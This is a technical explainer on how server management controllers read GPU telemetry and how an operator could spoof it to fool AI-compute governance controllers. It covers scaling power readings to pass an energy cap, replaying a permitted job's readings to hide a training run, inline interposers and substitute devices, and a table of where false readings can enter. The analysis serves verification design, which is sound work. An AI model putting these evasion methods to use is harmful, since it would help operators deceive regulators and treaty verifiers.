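# Spoofing the GPU readings that server-board governance controllers rely on

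## How a server's management controller reads a GPU

Graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic when a company trains or runs a large AI model, and a data-center server often holds eight of them. The server also contains a far smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), which monitors temperatures, runs the fans, logs faults and turns the machine on and off. Some proposals for governing AI compute would also have the BMC, or a device like it, run an agent that checks how the GPUs' owner uses them and perhaps enforces limits on that use. A device in that role is a governance controller.

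A governance controller sits outside the GPU chip and gets all its information about the GPU over a wire, such as power readings, temperature readings and a serial number. The operator, meaning the party that owns or runs the server, has possession of that wire and may want to spoof the readings, which means making the controller receive false ones. Spoofing would deceive the verifier, the party that relies on the readings without being near the machine. The verifier could be a regulator, a treaty inspector or the GPU's manufacturer. How hard spoofing would be depends on where each reading comes from and what handles it on the way to the controller.

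### A second computer on the board

A BMC has its own processor, memory and firmware. It runs on standby power, so it works whenever the server has electricity, even if the main processors are off or the operating system has crashed. It usually has its own network port. On the DGX H100, an eight-GPU server, NVIDIA gives the BMC a 1-gigabit Ethernet port, separate from the much faster ports that carry data between machines. An administrator can log in remotely through the BMC's port and restart a server that no longer responds to anything else.

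Readings taken this way are called "out-of-band" because they bypass the server's main operating system. Most engineers normally use the in-band route, in which a program on the main operating system calls the GPU driver, and the driver communicates with the GPU over PCI Express (PCIe), the fast connection that also carries the GPU's data. NVIDIA's standard program for this is nvidia-smi, a command-line tool built on a software library named NVML. NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi defines each number the tool prints.

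An operator with administrator rights can replace any layer of that in-band software. The BMC is attractive for governance because it runs its own software on a separate processor and can reach the GPU over a sideband link, a management connection separate from the main data connection.

The separation is not complete, though. NVIDIA (2024) notes in its product brief for the H100 NVL card that the out-of-band channel for setting power limits needs the driver loaded "for full functionality". In December 2025, a change to OpenBMC, an open-source firmware project for BMCs, added a command that fetches the GPU driver's version number through the GPU. The driver runs on the main operating system, so the BMC receives information about the operator's software through the GPU. Both nvidia-smi and the BMC also get their readings from the same card. If they show the same wattage, that is decent evidence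 against tampering with only one of the two paths, but no evidence about a problem upstream of both.

### Buses, and the messages that travel on them

The simplest sideband link is I2C, a bus that many chips can share, with one wire for a clock signal and one for data. Each chip has a short numeric address, usually seven bits long. A controller begins every exchange by sending an address, and only the chip with that address responds. SMBus is a stricter variant of I2C with added rules, such as those on timeouts, and server makers favor it for management. For the H100 NVL, NVIDIA lists one address for the GPU's SMBus interface and another for a small memory chip that holds inventory data. It also warns system designers against using two others, which the card's security chip may use.

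Sensors on such a bus generally send data only when requested, so the controller polls them: it reads each sensor in turn, pauses, and starts again. I2C is thousands of times slower than PCIe, but this hardly matters here because a power reading fits in four bytes.

Basic I2C and SMBus messages contain nothing that lets a controller distinguish the genuine chip from another device responding at the same address. SMBus has an optional checksum that catches errors caused by electrical noise, but an impostor can compute a valid one too.

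I3C is a faster successor to I2C that also lets a device raise an interrupt over the bus itself. In *Advancing Early Enablement, Validation, and Signoff of Manageability IP for Seamless dGPU-Server*, three Intel engineers, Choudhary, Agarwal and Pudhucherry, tested management messages over I3C with a bus-testing instrument in place of the BMC. With no driver on the host, they read energy, temperature, performance statistics and link speed from graphics cards, and more than 99.9% of message exchanges succeeded over more than 10,000 cycles. Out-of-band access therefore requires the driver only in particular designs.

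The protocols used over these buses have changed more than the buses themselves. NVIDIA's older method is the SMBus Post-Box Interface (SMBPBI). The controller writes a command and its arguments to a small fixed set of locations on the GPU, polls until the GPU has finished, and reads the result. This is register-style access, so the controller needs the vendor's command map, and another vendor's GPU would need a different one.

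Newer designs send messages in a common format instead. The Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP) gives every device an endpoint ID, splits long messages into packets and reassembles them, and works the same way over several kinds of wire. DMTF's *MCTP and PLDM Enhacements for OCP Use Cases*, a presentation from the industry body that publishes these standards, compares MCTP's role inside a server to that of TCP/IP on the internet. The protocols MCTP carries define what the messages mean, chiefly the Platform Level Data Model (PLDM), a standard set of management messages. A PLDM record might identify sensor 10 as belonging to GPU 1 and reporting in degrees Celsius, so a BMC can interpret the number without any vendor's private map. MCTP also carries SPDM, a protocol that components use to prove their identity.

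Blocker, Bodner and colleagues, engineers from NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google, combined these pieces in a shared design for the Open Compute Project (OCP), through which large data-center companies publish common hardware specifications. Their specification, *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, calls for PLDM sensors that a controller can reliably read once a second. They also acknowledge that vendors will have telemetry (readings a device reports about itself) that PLDM does not cover, and they define a format for vendor-specific messages over MCTP.

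NVIDIA took that second option. The GPU code in OpenBMC's *nvidia-gpu* module reads sensors through vendor-defined messages instead of PLDM's sensor messages. These messages extend the OCP format and have a standard outer structure, but NVIDIA defines their contents.

The last layer is Redfish, DMTF's standard for managing servers over a network with ordinary web requests. Redfish replies are short, structured text that any monitoring program can read. According to NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* page, Redfish is on by default in the DGX B300's BMC.

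### The path of one reading

In May 2025 Harshit Aghera, an engineer at NVIDIA, added a GPU power sensor to OpenBMC and published the output of a test on a GB200, which combines NVIDIA's Grace processor with its Blackwell GPUs. Aghera's *nvidia-gpu* reports a reading of 27.181 watts. A Blackwell GPU under heavy load draws roughly a thousand watts, so this one was presumably idle.

The number begins as an electric current on the board. The usual way to measure one is to route it through a resistor of tiny, known resistance and measure the voltage that appears across it. Dividing that voltage by the resistance gives the current, and multiplying the current by the supply voltage gives the power:

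power = supply voltage × (voltage across the resistor ÷ resistance)

If the supply were 12 volts and the resistor one thousandth of an ohm, 27.181 watts would correspond to about 2.27 amps, and the signal would be about 2.27 thousandths of a volt. An analog-to-digital converter samples this voltage many times a second and turns each sample into a number.

Firmware on the GPU side then scales and combines the samples. It also uses the result to keep the GPU under a power limit, which NVIDIA's manual says the GPU does by shifting between performance states. On the H100 NVL, the administrator can set that limit from 200 to 400 watts. The firmware reports the power reading externally as a whole number of milliwatts, in this case 27181.

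To get that whole number, OpenBMC's code has the BMC send an MCTP request to the GPU's endpoint ID, with the sensor's number and an averaging interval. The reply contains a completion code, a reason code and the power as a 32-bit integer. The routine checks that the reply decodes properly and that the completion code means success, divides the power by 1,000 to get watts, and stores the result. If the exchange fails, it logs an error and keeps the previous value. The 32-bit format is visible in the GB200 test output, which gives the sensor's maximum as 4,294,967.295 watts, the largest 32-bit integer read as milliwatts. A later version of the code sets the maximum at a more plausible 5,000 watts.

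The message format has a five-bit instance ID for matching each reply to its request. Until October 2025, OpenBMC's GPU code accepted replies without checking that they belonged to the current request. Marc Olberding of NVIDIA found the bug, which caused problems ranging from crashes to incorrect sensor readings, according to OpenBMC's change log. These problems did not involve an attack. The instance ID is meant only for matching messages, and its 32 possible values offer no protection against a device that deliberately imitates a reply.

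On many servers, another computer sits between the GPU and the BMC. When several GPUs share one large baseboard, that board has its own management controller. DMTF's *GPU Profile Use Cases* calls it the Accelerator Management Controller, which the server's main controller manages through Redfish; NVIDIA calls it the HMC. In the design by Blocker and colleagues, this intermediate controller provides all the readings over Redfish and also sends the urgent ones, power and temperature, over I2C or I3C. A single add-in card can have a smaller version of this arrangement. AMD's *Alveo Card Out-of-Band Management Specification for Server BMC* describes a "satellite controller" between the sensors and the BMC on Alveo accelerator cards, which are not GPUs.

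An intermediate device can be hard to notice with MCTP because bridges forward messages from one bus to another. A request that OpenBMC addresses to a GPU may pass through another controller on the way, and the power-reading code would be the same in both cases. GB200 boards contain at least one such device. OpenBMC's *nvidia-gpu* commits include support for a System Management Agent, typically a microcontroller, whose own temperature sensor read 34 °C in a test.

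Inside the BMC, the sensor program publishes the wattage on an internal message bus, where the Redfish web server reads it. A remote user with a password then receives a record with the sensor's name, the reading 27.181, the unit W and a health status of "OK". By then the figure has passed through a converter, the GPU's firmware, possibly a baseboard controller, and two programs on the BMC, but the record shows none of these steps.

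### Which links GPU servers use now

Public documents show which protocol the BMC uses to read a GPU more clearly than which physical link it uses. OpenBMC's change log, which runs to January 2026, shows the BMC reading GB200 boards and an eight-GPU platform called nvl32 over MCTP, but the sensor code does not depend on the underlying physical bus. AMI, which sells BMC firmware to server makers, lists four interfaces in its *NVIDIA® GPGPU Accelerator Pack* (2024): SMBPBI over I2C, SMBPBI over PCIe, MCTP over PCIe, and Redfish. The supported platforms include GB200, GB300 and HGX B300, but AMI does not specify which interfaces each platform uses. NVIDIA's specifications should contain this information, but its *Collateral References* page identifies them only by their numbers in NVOnline, its partner portal.

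The term "sideband" fits PCIe only loosely, because management messages over PCIe bypass the driver but share a physical connection with the GPU's ordinary data. Cisco adopted MCTP over PCIe for its C220 M6 and C240 M6 servers. A PCIe link needs the host fully powered, however, so a controller that has to work at other times also needs a slower, low-power bus such as I2C.

I3C and USB are the newer candidates. DMTF lists a version of MCTP for SMBus and I2C dated April 2020 and one for I3C dated March 2024, which Choudhary and colleagues still describe as an emerging standard. There is also a USB version, and DMTF's *Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP) Universal Serial Bus (USB) Transport Binding Specification* (2026) is a draft revision of it from March 2026. The draft is evidence that the standard is being worked on, but it doesn't show that any GPU server uses it.

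Management controllers probably read GPUs over a mixture of links. H100-generation cards offer SMBPBI over SMBus, the Blackwell boards in OpenBMC use MCTP messages, and firmware vendors keep supporting both. Designers of a governance controller would have to allow for several kinds of link, even within one manufacturer's products.

### What stands behind each reading

Power is the closest of the four to a plain physical measurement, though firmware scales and averages it before reporting it. In-band, NVIDIA reports the last measured draw and, on most recent GPUs, an average over the past second. One figure covers the GPU's board, while another covers the whole module, including an NVIDIA processor if there is one. Out-of-band, the December 2025 version of OpenBMC's polling loop reads the current power, peak power, accumulated energy, voltage and three temperatures, then waits for a configurable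 interval and repeats.

The extra power figures capture information that polling can miss. In one GB200 test, the current draw was 29.194 watts and the recorded peak was 80.933 watts, a spike that a controller sampling once a second could easily miss. The energy reading in another test was 269,947.856 joules, equivalent to drawing 27 watts for about two and three-quarter hours. A controller can check the energy figure against its own log of power readings. Since both come from the GPU, this check is useful against a clumsy alteration on the wire but much less so against altered firmware.

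Temperature readings also start with physical sensors. NVIDIA's brief for the H100 PCIe card (2022) defines three outputs. The first is the average of all the sensors inside the GPU. The second is the highest reading among the sensors in the card's high-bandwidth memory. The third, T.Limit, is the number of degrees left before software starts to slow the chip. The card's hardware halves the clock speed when T.Limit reaches −2 °C and shuts the GPU down at −5 °C.

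OpenBMC's tests on the GB200 show the same set, with 37.6875 °C for the GPU, 30 °C for its memory and a margin of a little over 57 °C. Redfish labels the margin "Synthesized" because logic on the GPU derives it from the other sensors. The average is also calculated, though more simply, and a verifier could not recover the individual sensor values from either. As with power, the OCP design calls for access once a second.

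NVIDIA defines utilization as the percentage of the last sample period during which at least one kernel (a program on the GPU) was executing. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product. Utilization involves no physical measurement, and a tiny kernel that uses a small part of the chip for the whole period counts as 100%, the same as a training run that keeps every part busy. Utilization can also be high when no customer's program is running, because a routine memory cleanup during driver start-up raises it. It is unavailable when the administrator has turned on Multi-Instance GPU, which partitions one GPU into as many as seven.

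OpenBMC's polling loop does not read GPU utilization, so a governance controller with only that loop's readings would have to infer how busy a GPU is from its power and temperature. Other out-of-band routes could supply utilization. The Redfish layout in the OCP design has a place for processor metrics under each GPU, and Choudhary and colleagues collected performance statistics over I3C.

The BMC can get a GPU's identity from several sources, which differ greatly in what they prove. The most basic is the FRU (field-replaceable unit) EEPROM, a small memory chip on the card. Blocker and colleagues require it to hold the board's manufacturer, product name, part number and serial number, and the BMC reads it over I2C or I3C before doing anything else. The chip returns its stored text on request and has no secret key, so another chip with the same contents would look identical to the BMC.

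The GPU can also report its own identity. Since July 2025, OpenBMC has fetched the serial and part numbers from the GPU with an inventory command over MCTP, retrying up to three times if the GPU doesn't respond. In-band, nvidia-smi shows a serial number that matches the one on the board's label, a unique identifier that doesn't appear on any physical label, and a 64-bit device identifier. The manual calls the first two "immutable", but this describes the values stored in the device, and anything able to write to the wire can send a message containing the same serial number.

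To prove its identity, a device needs a private key that it can use to sign a fresh random challenge. Copying the device's serial number doesn't let an impostor produce that signature. The H100 NVL has a separate security chip that checks the GPU's firmware before letting it start. The chip also supports remote attestation, which provides signed evidence of a device's identity and firmware. In the OCP design, the controller reads the memory chip, discovers the device over MCTP, authenticates it with SPDM, and only then begins continuous monitoring. The controller may repeat the authentication later, at a frequency set by whoever configures it.

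## What a governance controller would decide from the readings

A GPU manufacturer could build a governance agent into the GPU, where the agent would read the sensors without any external wire. The main argument for putting it in the server's management controller instead is that this would take less time. Data centers already hold millions of GPUs, and nobody can add circuits to a finished chip, but a technician can replace a controller.

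### Adding an agent to servers already in use

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that the on-chip route would take manufacturers roughly 1 to 4 years to add new hardware to all the leading designs for accelerators (GPUs and other chips specialized for AI). Older chips would then stay useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on data from the research institute Epoch AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts serious work. If that work started in December 2026, chips without the new hardware would remain useful until some time between mid-2030 and late 2034, or longer if the growth in computing power slowed.

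Petrie and Aarne's proposed hardware centers on a "guarantee processor", a small computer, simple enough for outsiders to audit, that collects data about an accelerator's work and checks it against agreed rules. It could then sign a certificate that the operator followed the rules, without revealing what the operator was computing. For existing accelerators, they suggest replacing a part that server owners can swap, such as the network interface controller, which connects the machine to the rest of the cluster, or the hardware management controller, their term for the BMC.

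The BMC is probably the easier of the two to swap. Some newer servers carry it on a plug-in card built to a common standard, the Datacenter Secure Control Module, so an owner can replace the card and keep the motherboard. NVIDIA's NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, uses a slightly smaller card with the same electrical connections. The GPUs' speed depends less on this card than on the network controller, and the card already receives information such as the board's power use.

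Petrie and Aarne also warn that an attacker may find a retrofitted part easier to decouple from the accelerator than one the manufacturer built in. The GPU would then keep working while the controller monitored something else or received fake data. They warn in particular that the management card's readings may be easier to spoof because the card sits off the main data path. They call a network controller a strong candidate because it carries traffic that a training run across many machines needs, which makes it harder to bypass. A sealed enclosure around the retrofitted part could make decoupling harder.

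### Rules for each kind of reading

A governance controller that found a broken rule could record the violation, alert the verifier, lower the GPU's power limit or switch the server off. On many servers, the BMC can already do the last two. The controller would decide whether to act from four kinds of reading, which suit different rules.

Power readings could inform the most decisions. A rule could cap the energy a server uses in a day, or the controller could look for the long stretches of high power typical of large training runs. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to use, and puts power monitoring among those deployable now, at least for coarse detection. Ansari cautions that power alone can't distinguish AI training from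 climate simulation, financial modeling or other heavy computing. An operator under an energy cap would want the reading to be too low, while one that had secretly moved its GPUs elsewhere might want it too high, so that an empty slot appeared to hold a working GPU.

A governance controller would rarely enforce a rule about temperature itself. It would use temperature to check the power reading, because nearly all the electricity a GPU draws turns into heat. The check is loose, since a cool GPU may be idle or may just have good cooling. A false temperature would mainly help an operator who had already falsified the power reading and needed the two to agree.

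A controller could use utilization readings to enforce a limit on working hours, or to check a promise to leave a group of GPUs idle during a pause in training. A false reading of zero would hide the GPUs' work. Utilization is a weak measure of how much computing a GPU has done, but this matters less for a promise of idleness, because any sustained activity would be a violation. However, the controller would need to get the reading by some means other than OpenBMC's polling loop.

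Identity readings could be used to check a registry, a list of advanced chips and where their owners keep them. Ansari considers registries feasible in the near term. The controller would report the serial number of each GPU in its server, and the verifier would compare the numbers with the list. An operator who spoofed these numbers could sell a registered GPU while the server kept reporting it as present, or run a smuggled GPU under a registered GPU's number. The other rules also depend on identity, because a correct power reading isn't evidence of an operator's compliance if it comes from the wrong GPU.

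### An energy cap on eight GPUs

Suppose a rule allows the GPUs in one server 50 kWh a day. The figure is invented, and the server holds eight GPUs that draw 700 watts each, the maximum for the H100 in NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers. If they run flat out all day, they use

8 × 700 W × 24 h = 134.4 kWh

which is more than two and a half times the cap. The governance controller works this out by reading each GPU's power once a second and adding up the results, a total of 691,200 readings a day. With honest readings, it would detect the violation a little before nine hours had passed.

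Now suppose the operator arranges for every power reading to arrive at 35% of its true value. Each GPU appears to draw 245 watts, and the daily total becomes

0.35 × 134.4 kWh = 47.04 kWh

so the server passes. The controller's software is intact and its arithmetic is right. The operator gets about 15 more hours a day of full-power computing than the rule allows, and any scaling factor below about 37% would have been enough.

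An energy cap like this would probably stand in for a cap on computation, the measure existing laws use. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ansari notes that a verifier can convert energy into a rough count of operations. If each GPU sustains 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible rate for training on an H100, the cap allows about 1.0 × 10²⁰ operations a day, but the server actually performs about 2.8 × 10²⁰. The conversion is imprecise even when the readings are accurate, because it depends on how efficiently the operator uses the chips.

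A more careful controller would compare the power readings with other data. The GPU's energy counter would show 134.4 kWh unless the operator had scaled that as well, and temperatures might look too high for 245 watts. The server's power supplies usually report their output to the BMC too, and they would show about 3,640 watts that the GPUs' readings didn't account for. Each comparison adds a number that the operator would have to falsify. Petrie and Aarne give this as a reason to combine data sources, but they specify independent ones, and the energy counter and power reading come from the same GPU.

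### Recognizing training

A rule against unauthorized training runs would need more than a daily total. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested how well software can recognize training from telemetry when someone is trying to hide it. They did 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the data-center B200, and recorded nine signals once a second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. Of these runs, 867 were training, and the researchers disguised 421 of those as other work. The rest were inference (running a finished model) or jobs such as physics simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

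Their classifier divides the record into short windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculates 166 statistics for each, including average power and how regularly it rises and falls. A set of 400 decision trees then votes on whether the GPU was training a model. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It missed about 1% of the training and wrongly flagged about 3% of everything else as training.

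If that second error rate held for each of the 2,880 half-minute windows in a day, a GPU that never trained anything would cause about 88 false alarms. A controller would have to combine many windows before doing anything drastic, or use a stricter threshold and miss more training.

The disguises became more sophisticated over five rounds, and after each round the researchers retrained the classifier on what they had learned. In the last round, the evaders could study the classifier's internal workings. When Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on disguises of this type that it had not trained on, it recognized between 43% and 87% of them. It did much better on disguised training spread over several GPUs, detecting at least 99.6% of it. That is encouraging for governance because the largest models need many GPUs, but the tests used at most eight GPUs in one machine. Two months earlier,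 Ansari had written that nobody had systematically tested this kind of classifier against deliberate evasion.

Rahman and Tajdari explain the result by the amount of computation that training requires. To train a model, a GPU has to run it forward and then calculate how to change each of its parameters, and the second step takes about twice as much computation as the first. Processing the same amount of text therefore takes around three times as much energy in training as in inference. An operator can spread that energy out over time but can't avoid using it. This is a strong argument about what the GPU does, but it offers no protection if the operator can alter the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assumed throughout that nobody had altered them.

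They also took their readings in-band, through NVML on the main operating system. A BMC with OpenBMC's polling loop would get only two of the nine signals, power and temperature, plus some extras such as voltage. The 98.2% figure can't be assumed to hold for such a controller, so it would need its own test.

Scaling the power readings, as in the eight-GPU example, might not defeat this classifier. The version designed for deployment first decides whether a job is AI, partly from power levels, and then separates training from inference by the pattern of the readings over time. The operator might get past the first stage by multiplying every power reading by 0.35, but this would preserve the pattern that the second stage uses. A replay, which replaces all the readings with a genuine record from a permitted job, would be more dependable and wouldn't require disguising the training itself.

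For a cloud provider watching its customers, honest readings are a reasonable assumption, because a customer who rents GPU time usually doesn't control the host system or the hardware. An operator that owns the server controls both. Rahman and Tajdari therefore attach three conditions to a real deployment:

- The monitoring agent must read the counters from a source the operator can't tamper with, such as a protected part of the GPU's firmware. Otherwise, they write, an adversary with software privileges "simply returns forged values".
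- A key rooted in the hardware must sign the telemetry on its way to the verifier, with protection against replay, so that the operator can't substitute readings from another job.
- The monitoring software must start through a secure boot process and provide attestation of its own code. This stops the operator from installing a version that, for instance, labels everything as inference.

These conditions assume an agent on or very close to the GPU. If the agent is in the BMC, the readings have to cross the sideband link to reach it. A BMC could run attested software and sign every report it sends to the verifier, and so appear from outside to meet the second and third conditions. But if the readings arrived over an ordinary I2C bus with no authentication, the BMC would have no way to check the numbers it signed.

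### What exists in December 2026

The nearest thing to a governance system in wide use is Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's free service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. When NVIDIA announced it in December 2025, it described the service as opt-in software that customers would install themselves, and said its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. But on November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the service as a measure against smuggling (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). NVIDIA gave no start date (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026).

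Unlike a governance controller, NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence collects readings through software on the host, the server's main computer, which an operator with administrator rights controls. NVIDIA describes this software as a read-only agent that collects power, temperature, utilization and error data with the company's in-band management tools and streams it to a cloud service. The service also runs a cryptographic check, daily or on request, in which an NVIDIA server compares attestation data from the GPU with expected values. The check works on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs but not on the H100's generation. NVIDIA's description mentions no signature on the power, temperature or utilization readings.

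The new requirement also concerns where GPUs are much more than what they do. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location from server telemetry and message travel times. Voltgrid News cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to identify the country in most cases, but it wouldn't show that a GPU had moved to another building nearby.

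No law, product or published license condition appears to rely on sideband readings for AI governance. The US government keeps individual export licenses confidential, so one of them could contain such a condition. The most recent US rule on the subject took effect on November 19, 2026. According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), it requires overseas data centers to get a license if they supply more than a set amount of processing performance to companies with headquarters in China. A regulator could work out how much a data center supplies from contracts and hardware lists.

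Congress may soon go further with the Chip Security Act, which would require the Commerce Department to impose either location tracking or inventory checks on exports of advanced AI chips. The Act isn't law yet, but Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that the last senator whose approval was necessary agreed on December 3 to attach it to the annual defense bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version a House committee passed in March. That version allows mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware, as well as periodic on-site audits, and gives the department up to a year to impose a requirement. A BMC that reported serial numbers could qualify, as could an auditor's occasional visits to count the GPUs. Since the purpose is to catch diverted chips, the text Rehman quotes includes no role for energy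 caps or training detection.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the act, plans a stricter bill in 2027 under which advanced GPUs would need a license to operate, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Something would have to verify the license before the chip could connect. For GPUs already in data centers, a replacement BMC would be one of the few places to put that check, and the BMC would then use the identity reading to decide whether a GPU could run at all.

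## Where a false reading can enter

A reading passes from the GPU to the verifier through several pieces of equipment, all in the operator's possession. The operator could interfere at seven places: the circuit that measures the GPU's current, the GPU's firmware, the link to the BMC, the bus address at which the GPU responds, the baseboard that holds the GPUs, the BMC, and the BMC's report to the verifier. Interfering on the link would require an interposer, a device inserted into a connection to read, block or change what passes through it. To interfere at the GPU's address, the operator would install a substitute, a device that responds to the BMC's requests in the GPU's place.

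If nothing on the link authenticates its messages, each position lets the operator make these changes:

| Position | Power | Temperature | Utilization | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing circuit | Scale it up or down | Only for sensors outside the chip | None | None |
| GPU firmware | Any value | Any value | Any value | Any serial number |
| Interposer on the link | Any value, or an old genuine one | Any value, or an old genuine one | Any value, or an old genuine one | Any serial number, but no fresh signature of its own |
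| Substitute at the GPU's address | Any value | Any value | Any value | A copied serial number, but no fresh signature of its own |
| Modified baseboard | Any value, for every GPU on the board | Any value, for every GPU on the board | Any value, for every GPU on the board | Any serial numbers, but no fresh signatures of its own |
| BMC | Any value | Any value | Any value | Any serial number, and a false record that a signature check succeeded |
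| Report to the verifier | Any value, unless the BMC signs it | Any value, unless the BMC signs it | Any value, unless the BMC signs it | Any serial number, unless the BMC signs it |

### Before the reading leaves the GPU

The firmware calculates power using an assumed value for a resistor in the measuring circuit. If the operator altered that circuit, every power reading could be wrong by roughly the same factor, and all the later equipment would pass on the wrong number unchanged. Utilization and the serial number wouldn't change, because neither comes from a measurement of current. The temperature sensors inside the chip are much harder to reach, but an operator can lower the true temperature by improving the cooling.

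Altered GPU firmware could falsify all four readings at once and keep them consistent with one another, but it is hard to install. On a card like the H100 NVL, an operator would need either a flaw in the security chip's firmware check or the manufacturer's help. A cloud company probably wouldn't get that help, but a government cheating on a treaty might be able to demand it from a chipmaker on its own territory. Kimpson, Baker and Graham point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that checks based on a chip's own counters rely on tamper-resistant read paths and attested monitoring firmware, which they say do not yet exist.

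### Why a device alongside the bus can't reliably replace a reply

A device on an I2C bus can only pull the data wire low, which sends a 0, or let go of it. The wire returns to high, a 1, only when every device has let go. Texas Instruments (2022) describes the result as a logical AND of everything the devices send. One device can therefore turn another's 1 into a 0, but not a 0 into a 1.

Suppose a GPU reports drawing 700 watts. At the same moment, another device connected in parallel on the same wires sends the number 245.

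| | Bits on the wire | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU sends | 1010111100 | 700 |
| The parallel device sends | 0011110101 | 245 |
| The BMC receives | 0010110100 | 180 |

The BMC receives a number that neither device sent. That number would change with the true reading, so the operator couldn't count on it being plausible. If the link uses SMBus's optional checksum, the two checksums would collide in the same way, and the BMC would probably reject the message.

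A parallel device could still record everything on the bus and corrupt replies. OpenBMC keeps the previous value when an exchange fails, so if a GPU's replies stopped getting through after an idle period, OpenBMC might go on reporting its idle power. However, the log would fill with errors, and a governance controller could treat a long run of them as a violation.

An attacker with access to the bus could also send commands when the bus was free. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (Erba, Castellanos and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which one message on a drone's internal bus put a motion sensor into power-saving mode while the flight controller kept reading it. Depending on the hardware, the controller then received the last genuine measurement, a default value, noise or nothing. Drones crashed or strayed more than 30 meters from their planned course, and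 the anomaly detectors that Erba and colleagues tested did not catch the attack. They also reviewed sensors from four manufacturers, all of which accepted configuration commands without authentication. A GPU is probably less exposed, because its firmware stands between the bus and most of its sensors, and an attacker could use only the commands that the firmware accepts.

An interposer avoids the collision because it sits inline, dividing the bus in two so that every message must pass through it. It answers the BMC at the GPU's address and sends requests to the GPU as the BMC would. The GPU's reply never reaches the BMC directly, so the interposer can substitute any number. It can also interfere with commands to the GPU. If a governance controller ordered a GPU to stay below 200 watts, an interposer could discard the order and report success. NCC Group's *TPM Genie* (2018) demonstrated an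 earlier attack from this position on the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that helps a computer prove what software it started. An interposer on the chip's bus undermined that proof.

### The SentryBus experiment

In *SentryBus*, More, Batista and colleagues (2026) built equipment to study how visible an inline device, or interposer, would be on I2C sensors. They distinguish four points at which someone could observe a reading: the bus on the sensor's side of the interposer, the bus on the host's side, the host's memory, and the telemetry that the host sends onward. In a GPU server, the host would be the BMC, and the telemetry would be its Redfish record. The SentryBus detector uses only the host's side of the bus, because a monitor installed in practice would probably sit beside the host. The other three points are used to establish what really happened.

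More and colleagues also separate attackers by where they connect:

- An inline interposer that changes replies can alter or replace a reading, replay an old one, delay it or withhold it.
- An inline interposer that changes commands can alter the sensor's settings, such as how often it takes a sample.
- A parallel controller can send its own reads and writes, collide with genuine messages, and keep the bus busy.
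- A replacement sensor can respond at the genuine sensor's address.
- A compromised host can change the sensor's settings, or change readings already in its memory.

More and colleagues ran the test on a wearable-health module that measures pulse with light and isn't a certified medical device. They pointed it at a controlled light source instead of a person. A small processor read the sensor 50 times a second. They timed 497 reads with the sensor connected directly and another 497 with an inline device that left the readings unchanged.

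The inline device increased the median read time from 935.375 to 943.250 microseconds, a difference of 7.875 microseconds, or 0.842%. Reads occurred every 20.001 milliseconds with or without the device, and the bus clock ran at the same speed. The device also left the content intact. The sensor reports brightness in two colors, and the averages on the two sides of the device agreed to within one unit.

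The inline device read the sensor on its own about 170 times a second, stored the latest result, and answered the host from that store instead of forwarding each request to the sensor. The readings that reached the host were typically about 3 milliseconds old and never more than 5.9. A BMC that polls a GPU once a second would not need readings that fresh. Because the device already answers from its own store, an attacker would only need to change the numbers in it.

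The device did affect read timing. Jitter, the variation in how long a read takes, rose from a standard deviation of 0.050 microseconds to 1.963, almost forty times as much. The longest reads were barely longer than the median, so the extra variation came from reads that finished a few microseconds early. The 7.875-microsecond shift in the median stands out even more, at over 150 times the original standard deviation. A monitor that timed each read to a fraction of a microsecond, and had a record of the same sensor without the device, could easily have detected the change.

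Detecting an interposer by its timing would probably be much harder on a GPU link. The pulse sensor's timing hardly varies because it replies from fixed circuitry. A GPU's firmware has to decode the request, fetch the number and build a reply, which may pass through another controller before it reaches the BMC. The natural variation could easily be many times 2 microseconds. The monitor would also need a baseline recorded before the operator could install anything, and many firmware updates would require a new one. The operator could also build a better interposer. More and colleagues accept that one that reproduced the sensor's timing, message structure and electrical behavior might evade a monitor on the host's side. Jitter is worth recording because removing it takes an attacker some effort, but a verifier shouldn't depend on it.

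SentryBus's own detector shows why baselines are difficult. It checks traffic against fixed rules, such as legal addresses and message lengths, and scores six kinds of statistical change, including timing, the order of operations, and how values move from one reading to the next. When More and colleagues compared the pass-through recording with a direct recording from another session, the detector flagged all 16 time windows because the lighting had changed. Its timing score didn't move, so it missed the timing evidence in the recording. On a GPU, a change of workload would alter the pattern of readings as much as the lighting did in this test.

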